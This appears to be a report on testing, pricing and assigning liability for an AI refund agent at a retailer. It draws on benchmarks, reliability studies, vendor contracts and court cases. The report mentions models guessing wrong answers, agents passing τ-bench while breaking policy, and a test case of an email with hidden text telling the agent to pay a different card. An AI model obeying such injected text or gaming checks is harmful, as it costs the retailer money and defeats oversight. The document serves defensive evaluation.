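| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 480 | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 580 | 45 | 375 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 650 | 175 | 175 | 50% |
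| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 790 | 120 | 90 | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher guessing rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. Which model suits the retailer depends on how much trouble a wrong answer causes compared with a hand-off. If staff can settle an unanswered case in three minutes but a wrong refund takes weeks to untangle, Argon's 500 unanswered cases may be less trouble than Fable's 120 wrong answers. The effort setting also matters, since Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate was 4% on medium effort and 11% on high.

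The retailer shouldn't apply these percentages to refunds, because the test measures what a model can recall, whereas the refund agent looks up each order. The closest equivalent in refunds is a search that finds no order, or a claim the refund policy doesn't cover. The retailer can include such cases in its own test to see whether the agent asks the customer, hands off the case, or invents an answer.

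### Tests built on business work

τ-bench comes closest to the retailer's problem among the public tests. Its makers worked at Sierra, the customer-service specialist. The retail part has a made-up shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and an agent with 15 tools, seven of which can change the records. A second AI model plays the customer. In one of the 115 tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but prefers whichever saves more money if the shop's rules allow only one.

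A program grades the agent by comparing the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the single correct outcome, and by checking that the agent's replies included the necessary amounts. The conversation itself can take any course. This grading is fast and objective, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could issue the return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy, and still pass.

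The GPT-4o scores are now out of date, as are those from two other well-known tests. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulated a small software company in which agents browsed internal websites, wrote code and messaged colleagues. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks without help. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), by Salesforce researchers, covered 19 kinds of task in sales, service and price quotation. Leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time when the request came in a single message and 35% when they had to hold a conversation.

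Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so those scores no longer show the state of the art. It is still worth asking a vendor how its agent's performance differs between a single message and a conversation. The email about the boots contained no order number, and a test made up only of complete requests wouldn't show how the agent handles a missing one.

Testers have kept making their tests harder. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes how τ²-bench added 114 telecoms tasks in which the customer also has to act, much as a caller to technical support has to restart a router. τ-trait varies the customer's personality and adds telecoms and remote healthcare, according to *CAST* (2026). τ³-Banking makes the agent search a large, disorderly collection of documents before it acts. Artificial Analysis used τ³-Banking in its overall index only briefly, replacing it with a test called AutomationBench-AA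 in September 2026, as its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* notes.

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company that sells workflow automation. Artificial Analysis has its own version, which its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes as 657 tasks across simulated copies of products such as Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Zendesk. Each task has objectives the agent must achieve and guardrails it must not break. An agent earns partial credit for completing some of the objectives, but breaking one guardrail reduces its score for the task to zero. That rule suits refunds well, because an agent that makes the correct payment and writes a polite letter shouldn't earn credit if it also deleted somebody's order. Gemini 4 Carbon led this test in late October 2026.

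EnterpriseOps-Gym, from ServiceNow, has 1,117 tasks in eight business areas. Agents work through MCP tools, and database queries check the final records. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times and reports the average success rate. It also runs a separate data-analysis test with 80 tasks, for which it reports how often a model succeeds in all five attempts at a task, the stricter kind of figure the retailer needs.

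Sierra, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Zapier all sell agents or automation, and each has produced a test that buyers might use to compare them. The tests don't look like advertisements, and Salesforce's results were unflattering to agents in general. But each vendor still decides which tasks count as normal work, and it can tune its products to its own test. Artificial Analysis reduces that problem for AutomationBench by running it independently on tasks that aren't public.

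Even a well-made test can contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When they used only the other 26 tasks, scores rose significantly. Confidence ratings also looked better, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confidently right appear overconfident. The retailer will write its own answer key and should expect to find errors in it.

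Public tests are mainly useful to the retailer for drawing up a shortlist. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that rankings change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge, so the retailer has only a weak reason to choose a supplier for a lead of two or three points on tasks other than its own.

### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conducted the most thorough recent study of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the cleaned airline tasks and on a test of web research and file handling. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats, or made tools fail 20% of the time.

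Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on open-ended research. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. This matters in customer service because customers word the same request differently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt a task.

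The researchers also set the models to their least random setting where one existed, and results still varied between runs. Small numerical differences in how busy servers process requests can change an answer. A vendor therefore can't promise identical behaviour just because it has turned the randomness off.

This study's evidence is limited. It used only two tests, built the agent only one way for each, included only 26 airline tasks, and relied on an AI model to judge violations. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are already behind those on sale in December 2026. Still, the study doesn't support the common assumption that a more capable model will be proportionately more dependable, and the retailer can check that assumption itself at modest cost.

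### How companies test their agents

Companies that build AI products often test them informally. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 such companies and found that at 70% of them, developers did the testing as a side task. 26% had no explicit criteria for good work, and about 63% had low confidence that a model update improved their product. With so few companies, each percentage could easily be off by 15 or 20 points, and the survey accompanied a new benchmark whose makers had an interest in finding existing testing inadequate. Even so, a buyer can't assume that its vendor tests rigorously.

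*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on a larger group, through a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 in-depth interviews. It found that teams made agents reliable mainly through the design of the surrounding system. According to survey figures quoted in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Models have improved since then, and some of those limits may now be looser. But these teams had agents doing real work, and they had deliberately restricted what the agents could decide.

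### A test for the refund agent

The retailer can build a useful test from its own files. It starts by drawing 300 refund requests at random from the past year, so that the sample includes both the January rush and quiet weeks. Two experienced employees then decide independently what should have happened in each case, since the staff who handled it may have made mistakes. Where the two disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and the retailer has to fix it before counting an agent's answer as wrong.

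It then adds about 100 rare or hostile cases that a random sample would mostly miss:

- an item priced at $200.50, just over the limit
- an order that the shop has already refunded
- a gift, where the person complaining isn't the person who paid
- two orders that both contain boots
- an order system that times out halfway through
- an email with hidden text telling the agent to pay a different card (a later section deals with such attacks)

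The retailer reports the results for these awkward cases separately. If it mixed 100 of them with 300 ordinary cases, the combined success rate would be based on a mix that doesn't occur in any real month. It also withholds some cases from the vendor, which might otherwise adjust the agent to pass only the test cases.

The agent works on a copy of the order, payment and accounting systems, with test payments in place of real ones. It attempts each of the 400 cases five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. The retailer restores the copy between attempts so that a refund from one run doesn't affect the next. In another round, the retailer rewords the customers' emails, because wording mattered so much in Rabanser and colleagues' results.

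A program then grades the final state of the records. For the split boots, the payment system should show one refund of $80 to the original card, the order should be marked as refunded, the accounts should match, and nothing else should have changed. The agent's closing message doesn't count as evidence. Because of the gap in τ-bench's grading, the retailer should also search the action log for forbidden steps the agent took to reach a correct result, such as opening another customer's file.

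Whether a refusal letter explains the decision clearly is a matter of judgement that a database query can't grade. If the retailer wants an AI model to grade 2,000 letters, it should first have employees grade perhaps 200 of them without seeing the AI's grades. Overall agreement between the two sets of grades is a misleading check, because if 95% of letters are fine, a grader that approves every letter will match the employees' grades 95% of the time and catch no bad ones. The retailer needs to know what share of the bad letters the grader found, and it may have to write some bad ones on purpose to get enough. Artificial Analysis uses panels of AI judges from three developers for some of its tests, to reduce bias towards a judge's own family of models. The retailer could at least choose a grader from a different developer than the agent's.

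If the agent does well, it can run alongside staff on live requests without any power to act. It reads each new email and records what it would do, while an employee handles the case. The employee shouldn't see the agent's proposal before deciding, because people tend to go along with a suggestion they have already seen. Afterwards a supervisor reads the cases where the two disagreed, and a sample of those where they agreed, since both can make the same mistake. This stage tests the agent on this month's customers and products instead of last year's. However, the agent can't ask customers its own questions, so the comparison becomes less useful once a conversation starts.

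Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum thresholds for an agent to meet before it leaves the test environment. The retailer should set its thresholds before it sees any results, because a team that has spent three months on a project will find reasons to accept 91% when it had hoped for 95%. The natural comparison is with how staff perform on the same cases. If employees decide 96% of refunds correctly, a retailer that demands 99.9% from the agent would keep using employees even if the agent made fewer mistakes.

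### What a clean result allows

Making no serious errors in the 300 ordinary cases doesn't prove that the agent is safe. An agent with a true serious-error rate of 1% would produce the same result about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 5%). At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1%, which for the retailer means 100 serious errors a month. An agent with a rate of 0.5% would pass more than one time in five.

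When a test finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is three divided by the number of cases. The retailer would need about 3,000 cases with no serious errors to lower that limit to 0.1%, or ten serious errors a month. One serious error among 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Repeats don't count towards these numbers. Running sixty cases five times each gives 300 results but covers only 60 situations, and the agent may fail in others. Repeats measure consistency, but estimating how often serious errors will occur in the retailer's real traffic requires new cases. This is a strong reason to include the stage alongside staff, which supplies 10,000 new cases a month. A month with no serious errors found would lower the plausible limit on their rate to about 0.03%, or three a month, provided that the supervisor would have noticed any that occurred.

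Even then, some errors are too rare or too harmful for sampling to be enough. Tests can't show that the agent will never pay out $50,000, so the retailer has to rely on the $200 limit in the payment software.

### When fixed steps should replace the model's choice

The payment limit takes one decision away from the model. The retailer can go further and have code carry out every step whose order never changes. Suppose code performs five of the eight steps, from checking the limit to recording the result, without error. The model then performs only three steps, each with a 98% chance of being correct, and the chance of a correct refund rises from 85% to about 94%.

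Fixed steps also address a weakness in how agents order their actions. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but varied the order. This hardly matters for an internet search, but when handling a refund, an agent could write to the customer before the payment has gone through.

A step suits fixed code if the retailer can state the rule exactly, especially if a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse. The model should handle the parts that need interpretation, such as reading the email and judging whether the photograph shows a fault.

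A fixed sequence is less flexible than an agent that chooses its own steps. A customer may have paid half with a gift card, want a refund on one boot's replacement sole, or have closed the original bank account. The agent might find a sensible solution, but the fixed sequence stops and sends the case to staff unless somebody has written a branch for it. Each branch needs upkeep, and after two years the workflow may be as tangled as the software the agent was supposed to replace. Fixed steps also can't correct an earlier mistake, such as picking the wrong customer order.

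Some people in the industry argue that better models will make all this scaffolding unnecessary. They may well be right about interpretation. The argument is less convincing for payment and bookkeeping, where the correct sequence is already known, so even a perfect model could only match the code and would cost more.

Vendors have moved towards this division of labour, as with Salesforce's Agent Script. *CRMArena-Pro*, a paper by Salesforce researchers, had given some support for this approach. It found that agents were better at carrying out workflows than at the other business skills, with the best succeeding over 83% of the time. But a failure rate anywhere near one in six is far too high for a payment routine, and ordinary code doesn't fail that often.

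### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and policy, so the retailer should repeat the test when any of them changes. This is especially important after a model update, because a model that is better overall can be worse at one job. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' overall index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, where it more often left out key facts. GPT-6.2 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra but guessed more, at 59% compared with 50%.

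If the vendor chooses the model, the retailer may not know that it has been updated. The contract should therefore require notice of model changes and ideally let the retailer stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

Retesting takes less work than the first test because the cases and the answer key already exist. The retailer can also detect smaller changes if it runs the old and new versions on the same cases and looks only at those where the result changed. Suppose the new version fails 12 of the 300 ordinary cases that the old one passed, and passes four that the old one failed. The success rate has dropped by less than three percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from chance if each version had been tested on a separate sample. But if the two versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven among the 16 changed cases would occur about 8% of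 the time. This doesn't prove that the new version is worse, but it is a good reason to read the 12 failures before switching.

An agent can get worse when its surroundings change, even if nobody has changed its software. The retailer might start selling electronics, extend its returns period for Christmas, or attract customers who have learned which phrases get a refund. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time for this reason. Testing a fresh sample of perhaps 100 recent cases every quarter would catch the larger shifts. The retailer should also replace some of the old cases each time, because a vendor that has seen the same 300 for two years will have learned to pass them.

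## Working out the price and who pays for mistakes

The retailer's tests give it two of the numbers it needs to judge an agent's price: how often the agent hands a case to staff, and how often it makes a mistake that nobody catches. The price itself takes some work to pin down. Vendors charge in at least five ways, and each rewards the vendor for something different. (The list prices below are real, but all the retailer's figures are illustrative.)

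### Five ways of charging

Business software has traditionally cost a fixed amount per employee. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists add-ons for sales and service staff at $125 per user per month, which lets those employees use agents without metering. The add-ons cover agents that help staff handle refunds, but not an agent that answers shoppers unattended. The vendor earns more when a company licenses more people, whether or not they use the software, and TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* points out that some users barely use the tools they have.

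Under per-conversation pricing, Salesforce charges $2 regardless of how long the conversation lasts or how it ends. It therefore has no reason to prolong a conversation, but it earns as much from a useless answer as from a good one.

Credits are prepaid units that an agent uses up as it works. Salesforce sells 100,000 for $500, and a standard action, such as looking up a record, uses 20, or $0.10. Handling the refund for the boots takes four actions and costs $0.40, and each needless repeat of a search adds $0.10. In one of Salesforce's own examples, an agent booking a repair visit searches for appointment times a second time, and Salesforce charges for that search like any other action.

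Buyers should check the arithmetic in such examples. Salesforce lists a four-action phone call at $0.15, which is the price of one voice action. The call uses 120 credits, or $0.60, and Salesforce's monthly total of $180 for 300 calls matches $0.60 per call. The examples leave out other metered charges, such as those for Data 360. Unused credits expire at the end of the subscription term, so a retailer that buys enough credits for every month to be as busy as January will waste some.

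A newer method is to charge only for cases the agent resolves. Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent, a ready-made customer-service agent. Fin, which Salesforce agreed in June to buy, charges $0.99 per "outcome", plus $49 for a base plan.

Large customers can instead negotiate a flat fee. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* describes Salesforce's Agentic Enterprise License Agreement, which gives unlimited use of Agentforce, Data 360 and the integration software MuleSoft for a fixed sum over two or three years. The customer knows its bill in advance, and Salesforce bears the cost of heavy use. Miguel Milano, then Salesforce's chief revenue officer, said the company was willing to lose money on some AI deals. That makes renewal a risk for the buyer, because its staff and processes will depend on the product by then and Salesforce may try to recover its losses.

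The table applies these prices to the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests. It assumes that the agent settles 7,000 and hands 3,000 to staff.

| Way of charging | List price | Monthly bill | What earns the vendor more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per employee | $125 per user | $2,500 for 20 staff, who still handle every request | More licences |
| Per conversation | $2 | $20,000 | More conversations |
| Per action | $0.10 | $4,000 at four actions per request | More actions per request |
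| Per resolution (Salesforce) | $2 | $14,000 | More cases that count as resolved |
| Per outcome (Fin) | $0.99 | $6,930 to $9,900, plus the base plan | More resolutions and planned hand-offs |
| Flat agreement | Negotiated | Fixed | A higher fee at renewal |

Paying per action looks cheapest here, but that depends heavily on how many actions each request takes. At 14 actions per request, it would cost as much as Salesforce's per-resolution price, which also covers the agent's use of Data 360.

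### Salesforce's changes of mind

Salesforce has tried all of these methods in two years. It launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation, which was easy to explain but unpopular with customers. Martin's *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift* quotes a consultant who complained that this pricing limited flexibility and obscured costs. In May 2025, Salesforce introduced credits so that a quick lookup no longer cost as much as a long exchange (Salesforce, 2025).

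Credits made the bill harder to predict, and that October Salesforce presented its flat agreement. Marc Benioff said no single pricing model suited every company, ITPro reported. By the end of the year, Salesforce said per-user pricing would likely be the norm for AI because customers wanted predictable bills. In June 2026, it announced that customers could pay per resolution from July.

In August, Benioff told investors that Salesforce was "still trapped in some ways in old per user pricing models" (Wilkinson, 2026, *Salesforce's Outcome-Based Pricing*). A few weeks later, the company introduced three new per-user editions, which cost $195, $395 or $550 per user per month and include between 500,000 and 2.75 million credits. The smallest allowance would cover 6,250 refunds at four actions each, fewer than the retailer's requests in one month.

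The CODEW's *Enterprise Software Watch* (2026) reported on 21 September that Salesforce was also piloting a new pricing model. It said software vendors more widely were moving to charge for results, in addition to per-user fees and increasingly instead of them. Per-user fees remain in use, however, and Salesforce presented AIforce Max at $550 per user the same month. LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) warned that the growing number of pricing models could cause friction with customers. A retailer signing this winter should budget on a published price and, given the pilot, ask for a short contract.

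The most ambitious version ties the fee to the customer's profits. Dong Jing, in *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件"定价模式"*, summarises a report by the technology site The Information that Salesforce was offering custom contracts based on added revenue or savings in customer service. Benioff gave the example of charging $2 for earning the customer $20 or $40. OpenAI had begun letting some large customers pay only for completed tasks.

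A fee based on savings requires an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. Suppose the retailer drops the supplier of the boots that split, and refund requests fall by a fifth. The vendor might claim part of the saving, although its agent did nothing to cause it. In guidance that Dong cites, the payments company Stripe warns that customers may dispute who deserves the credit unless the contract settles it in advance.

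Charging by result is still a minority practice. Futurum Group's *Salesforce's Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* puts it at 18.7% of enterprises, based on a survey of 830 decision-makers in the first half of 2026.

### What counts as resolved

Fin, formerly called Intercom, counts a case as resolved if, after the agent's last answer, the customer either confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. It calls the second kind an "assumed resolution", which includes customers who gave up as well as those who got what they needed.

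Fin doesn't charge if its agent asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, or if the customer asks for a person. It charges at most once per conversation in a billing period. It used to charge per resolution but now charges per "outcome", which also includes a hand-off that the buyer has planned in advance (Intercom calls this a "Procedure handoff"). The retailer's rule that any refund above $200 goes to staff could be such a procedure. The retailer would then pay Fin $0.99 for collecting the details and an employee for deciding the case. That may be fair, since collecting the details saves the employee time, but a buyer that budgeted for resolutions alone would be surprised.

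Salesforce's rules for its Help Agent are different. Martin reports them in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, citing Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive. A session counts as resolved if it had at least two turns of messages, the customer's last feedback wasn't explicitly negative, and the customer either didn't go to a human or gave explicitly positive feedback. Silence for two hours in a messaging channel, or ten minutes on the phone, ends the session, and Salesforce bills $2. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje answered that Salesforce can't see why customers leave or what they do next.

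In the earlier retailer example, 480 shoppers a month stopped writing and phoned instead. If each had exchanged a couple of messages first, Salesforce could bill the retailer $960 for them, and it would also have to pay staff to answer the calls.

Other vendors count resolved cases differently. My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* reports that the customer-service company Zendesk waits for 72 hours of inactivity before it counts a case as resolved, while Sierra counts outcomes that customers confirm. My AskAI sells a competing product, so a buyer should check this with the vendors. Waiting 72 hours is a better test than waiting two, because a shopper may not notice until the next day that her refund hasn't arrived.

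A bigger problem for refunds is that all these definitions depend on whether the shopper is content. An agent that paid every claim in full, including the fraudulent ones, would leave very few shoppers complaining and give its vendor a high resolution rate. The retailer needs a definition that also depends on its own records. For example, the vendor could charge only if the payment matched the policy and the shopper didn't get in touch again within 14 days, and someone the vendor doesn't employ could check a sample each month. In a dispute, Salesforce offers transcripts and session counts, which would show whether it had applied its own rules correctly but not whether a refund was right.

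Even Salesforce's figures for its own help site illustrate the difficulty. In June it said its agent had handled 4.3 million inquiries and resolved 70% of them. By late August, it reported more than 5 million conversations and a 64% resolution rate. If both counts used the same definition, the agent would have resolved only around a quarter to a third of the cases added since June, so the definitions probably differed. At $2 per resolution, a six-percentage-point difference would change the retailer's bill by $1,200 a month.

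### The cost of one refund request

The vendor's price is only part of what a request costs. The retailer also pays staff for the cases the agent hands over, and it loses money on mistakes. The average cost of a request is

**c + hH + uL**

where

- *c* is the vendor's price per request
- *h* is the share of requests the agent hands to staff, and *H* is what it costs staff to handle one
- *u* is the share of all requests in which the agent makes a mistake that nobody notices in time, and *L* is the average loss from such a mistake

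Suppose the vendor charges $1 per request, the agent hands off 30% of requests to staff at $6 each, and 2% of requests contain an unnoticed mistake that costs $50. The average cost per request is $1 + $1.80 + $1 = $3.80. It would cost $6 per request if staff handled everything, so the agent saves $2.20 per request, or $22,000 a month at 10,000 requests. The vendor receives only $10,000 of the $38,000 monthly cost.

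The price and the hand-offs come to $2.80, which leaves $3.20 for mistakes before the agent costs as much as staff. If each mistake costs $50, the agent stops being cheaper when *u* reaches 6.4%. This assumes staff never make mistakes. If they made the same kind of mistake in 2% of the cases they handled, including the hand-offs, the limit would rise to 7.8%.

The figure for *H* usually gets too little scrutiny. The average request may cost $6 in staff time today, but the agent settles the easy ones and leaves staff the harder ones, such as gift cards and split parcels. If a handed-off case costs $10, the total becomes $5.00 and more than half of the saving disappears. The retailer also doesn't realize the saving until it reduces staff hours or gives people other useful work.

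*L* is an average, so a single bad case can change it a lot. The retailer expects 200 unnoticed mistakes a month. If one of them costs $5,000, perhaps because the agent sent a customer's address to a violent ex-partner and the retailer had to settle a claim, the average loss rises from $50 to about $75 and the cost per request rises to $4.30. (The formula doesn't include the harm to the customer.) It's therefore sensible to calculate routine losses this way and deal with rare, severe ones separately, through payment limits and insurance.

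### Set-up, testing and review

The formula leaves out what the retailer spends to set up and maintain the agent. Suppose it spends $60,000 on connections and instructions and $20,000 on testing. Spread over 240,000 requests in two years, these costs come to $0.33 per request. Checking 5% of the 7,000 cases the agent settles each month, at $3 per check, adds about $0.11 per request. If an employee spends half her time updating the instructions and reading complaints, that time costs $4,000 a month and adds $0.40 per request.

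The full cost is now about $4.64, and the monthly saving has fallen from $22,000 to about $13,600. The highest tolerable rate of unnoticed mistakes has also fallen, from 6.4% to 4.7%. The saving still covers the cost of set-up and testing in about five months.

A shop with the same fixed costs but only 1,000 requests a month would do badly. Each request would cost over $11, including $3.33 for set-up and testing and $4 for the half-time employee. Such a shop needs a fixed workflow or a product that works with little preparation.

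*Salesforce after Dreamforce* (Vellante and Gilbert, 2026) cites customer interviews by the research firm Qualitate in which most organisations were still running Agentforce as a pilot or proof of concept. A pilot rarely reveals these costs, because the vendor often supplies engineers and free credits, and the company's best people watch every case. Vellante and Gilbert also point out that more usage brings a vendor more revenue but doesn't necessarily bring the customer more value.

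### When the vendor gains from a bad decision

The formula also shows how a price can encourage the wrong behaviour. If the retailer pays $1 whether or not the agent finishes a case, a hand-off costs it another $6, while letting the agent decide costs $50 times the chance of an unnoticed mistake. The agent should hand off any case where that chance is above 12%. If the vendor instead charges $2 per resolution, the retailer saves $2 by handing off, so the threshold falls to 8%. But the vendor gets paid only when the agent keeps the case, which gives it a reason to make the agent hand off fewer cases.

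Suppose the vendor retunes the agent so that it hands off 20% of requests instead of 30%, and unnoticed mistakes rise from 2% to 4%. The vendor's revenue rises from $14,000 to $16,000 a month. The retailer's cost per request, before set-up and review, rises from $4.20 to $4.80, leaving the retailer $6,000 a month worse off. The vendor's dashboard would show this as an improvement in the resolution rate.

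All of this can happen without bad faith, because a product team that watches one number will improve that number. The retailer can protect itself by setting its own hand-off rules and tracking mistakes separately.

Payment by result has advantages over payment by action. The vendor bears the computing cost of failed attempts, so it has a reason to make the agent efficient and to turn down work the agent can't do. But the vendor's risk is small compared with the buyer's. If the agent fails and the shopper asks for a person, Salesforce doesn't collect its $2 fee. If the agent sends a refund to the wrong card, the retailer loses $50 on average, and Salesforce may still collect the fee.

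### What vendors' contracts cover

The retailer might expect to recover that $50 from the vendor. Under standard terms, it usually can't.

Salesforce's Main Services Agreement has for years capped the company's total liability at what the customer paid for the service in the twelve months before the first incident. It also excludes lost profits and indirect losses. OpenAI and Anthropic used the same twelve-month measure in the business terms they published in 2025. A retailer that pays $10,000 a month could therefore recover at most $120,000, even if a fault exposed every customer's records. Vendors revise these terms often and negotiate with large customers, so the version attached to the retailer's own order is the one that applies.

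The cap matters only if the vendor has broken a promise, and vendors promise little about accuracy. Salesforce warrants that its services will work materially as its documentation describes. An occasional wrong decision by an AI model doesn't obviously breach that warranty. In their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic disclaimed any warranty that outputs would be accurate. They made the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suited its purpose, including whether a person should review them. These terms are hard to reconcile with advertising an agent as a way to avoid human review.

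All three companies offer an indemnity, which is a promise to defend the customer against certain claims by outsiders and pay the resulting damages. It mainly covers intellectual property. The vendor might take over the case if a photographer sued the retailer because the vendor's software infringed her copyright, but the retailer would have to handle a shopper's lawsuit over a wrongly refused refund itself. In turn, Salesforce's customers agree to defend Salesforce against some claims that arise from their own data or from unlawful use of the service.

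When the retailer buys its agent from an application vendor that uses another company's model, it has no contract with the model developer. If a model update causes the mistakes, the retailer has to claim against the application vendor, whose own claim against the developer is probably capped as well.

One argument for these terms is that the buyer can often prevent a loss more cheaply than the vendor can, because the buyer writes the refund policy, sets the permissions and decides how many cases to check. Another is that a vendor charging $1 per request would have to raise its price to cover $50 losses. In the example, expected losses are also $1 per request, so covering all of them would roughly double the price. The case for these terms is weaker for mistakes only the vendor could have prevented, such as those caused by a model update it didn't announce.

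It makes sense to negotiate over those mistakes. A vendor is unlikely to accept liability for every wrong refund, but it might agree to repay refunds that its platform sent twice, or to accept a higher liability cap for leaked customer data. It could also credit fees if the success rate on an agreed test falls below a stated level. Cognition, which sells a programming agent, has gone further than most vendors. Dong reports that the company promises business customers up to $10 million in credits if the engineering work they receive is worth less than they paid. These credits are only a discount on future purchases and wouldn't compensate anyone for damage.

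### Who answers to the customer

The retailer can't make the shopper take the complaint to its vendor. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Air Canada's policy, on another page of the same site, ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

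Air Canada suggested in its defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, or C$812 including interest and fees.

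The decision binds no other court, and Air Canada submitted little evidence. But the reasoning is ordinary, and courts elsewhere are unlikely to let companies disown what their software tells customers. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's because the agent can act on them. If the retailer's agent promises a $150 refund that the policy doesn't allow, the retailer may have to honour it. Air Canada lost even though its chatbot had linked to the page with the correct policy, so a disclaimer in the chat window that AI can make mistakes may not help much.

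*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, concerns whether a vendor can also be liable to people who aren't its customers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and was rejected every time. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they had delegated one of their own functions to it. She distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria by rote from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, as Mobley alleged Workday's did.

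In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action open to rejected applicants aged 40 and over. The ruling was preliminary, and Workday can ask the court to reverse it after the evidence has been gathered. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated.

The case rests on employment-discrimination law, so it gives a shopper who is refused a refund no claim against the agent's vendor. But under its reasoning, the more decisions any vendor's agent makes, the harder it is for the vendor to argue that the agent is merely the customer's tool. The buyer isn't freed from liability either, since an employer that delegates a decision normally remains liable for it.

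### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. She still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, can presume the defect or the causal link. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, which could include a model developer. Makers can't exclude this liability by contract.

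For a company that buys agents, the directive does less than its reputation suggests. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes
- the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes

The directive does not cover purely business losses, so the retailer has no claim under it if the agent pays 500 refunds twice. A shopper who is wrongly refused $80 has no claim under it either, because her loss is purely financial. Consumer or contract law may well help her, though. She might have a claim under the directive if a defective agent told her that a faulty heater was safe to use and the heater burned her.

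The retailer could even face a claim itself, since a business that substantially modifies a product can count as its maker. Courts haven't yet had a chance to decide whether writing instructions for an agent and connecting it to new tools could amount to a substantial modification. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Business losses therefore remain a matter for contracts and each country's own law.

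### Insurance

Business insurance often covers employees' mistakes, but it may not cover an agent's, because some insurers have been trying to exclude them. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, so it could rule out a claim with only a slight connection to AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

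Insurers worry most that many customers could suffer a loss at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. That scenario is plausible because nearly all business agents run on models from three developers.

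Other insurers are selling cover for AI failures. Munich Re has insured against underperforming AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It can pay out if an AI system does worse than it did when the insurer assessed it, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard that vendors have to meet. These products are too new for anyone to know how readily insurers will pay claims.

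The retailer shouldn't insure its 200 routine mistakes a month. It can predict them, so an insurer would charge the expected $10,000 plus its costs and profit. Insurance is worth buying for losses the retailer couldn't absorb, such as a leak of customer records or a fault that pays thousands of refunds before anyone stops it. An ordinary liability policy may not cover the refunds, even without an AI exclusion, because the retailer would have lost its own money and nobody would be suing it.

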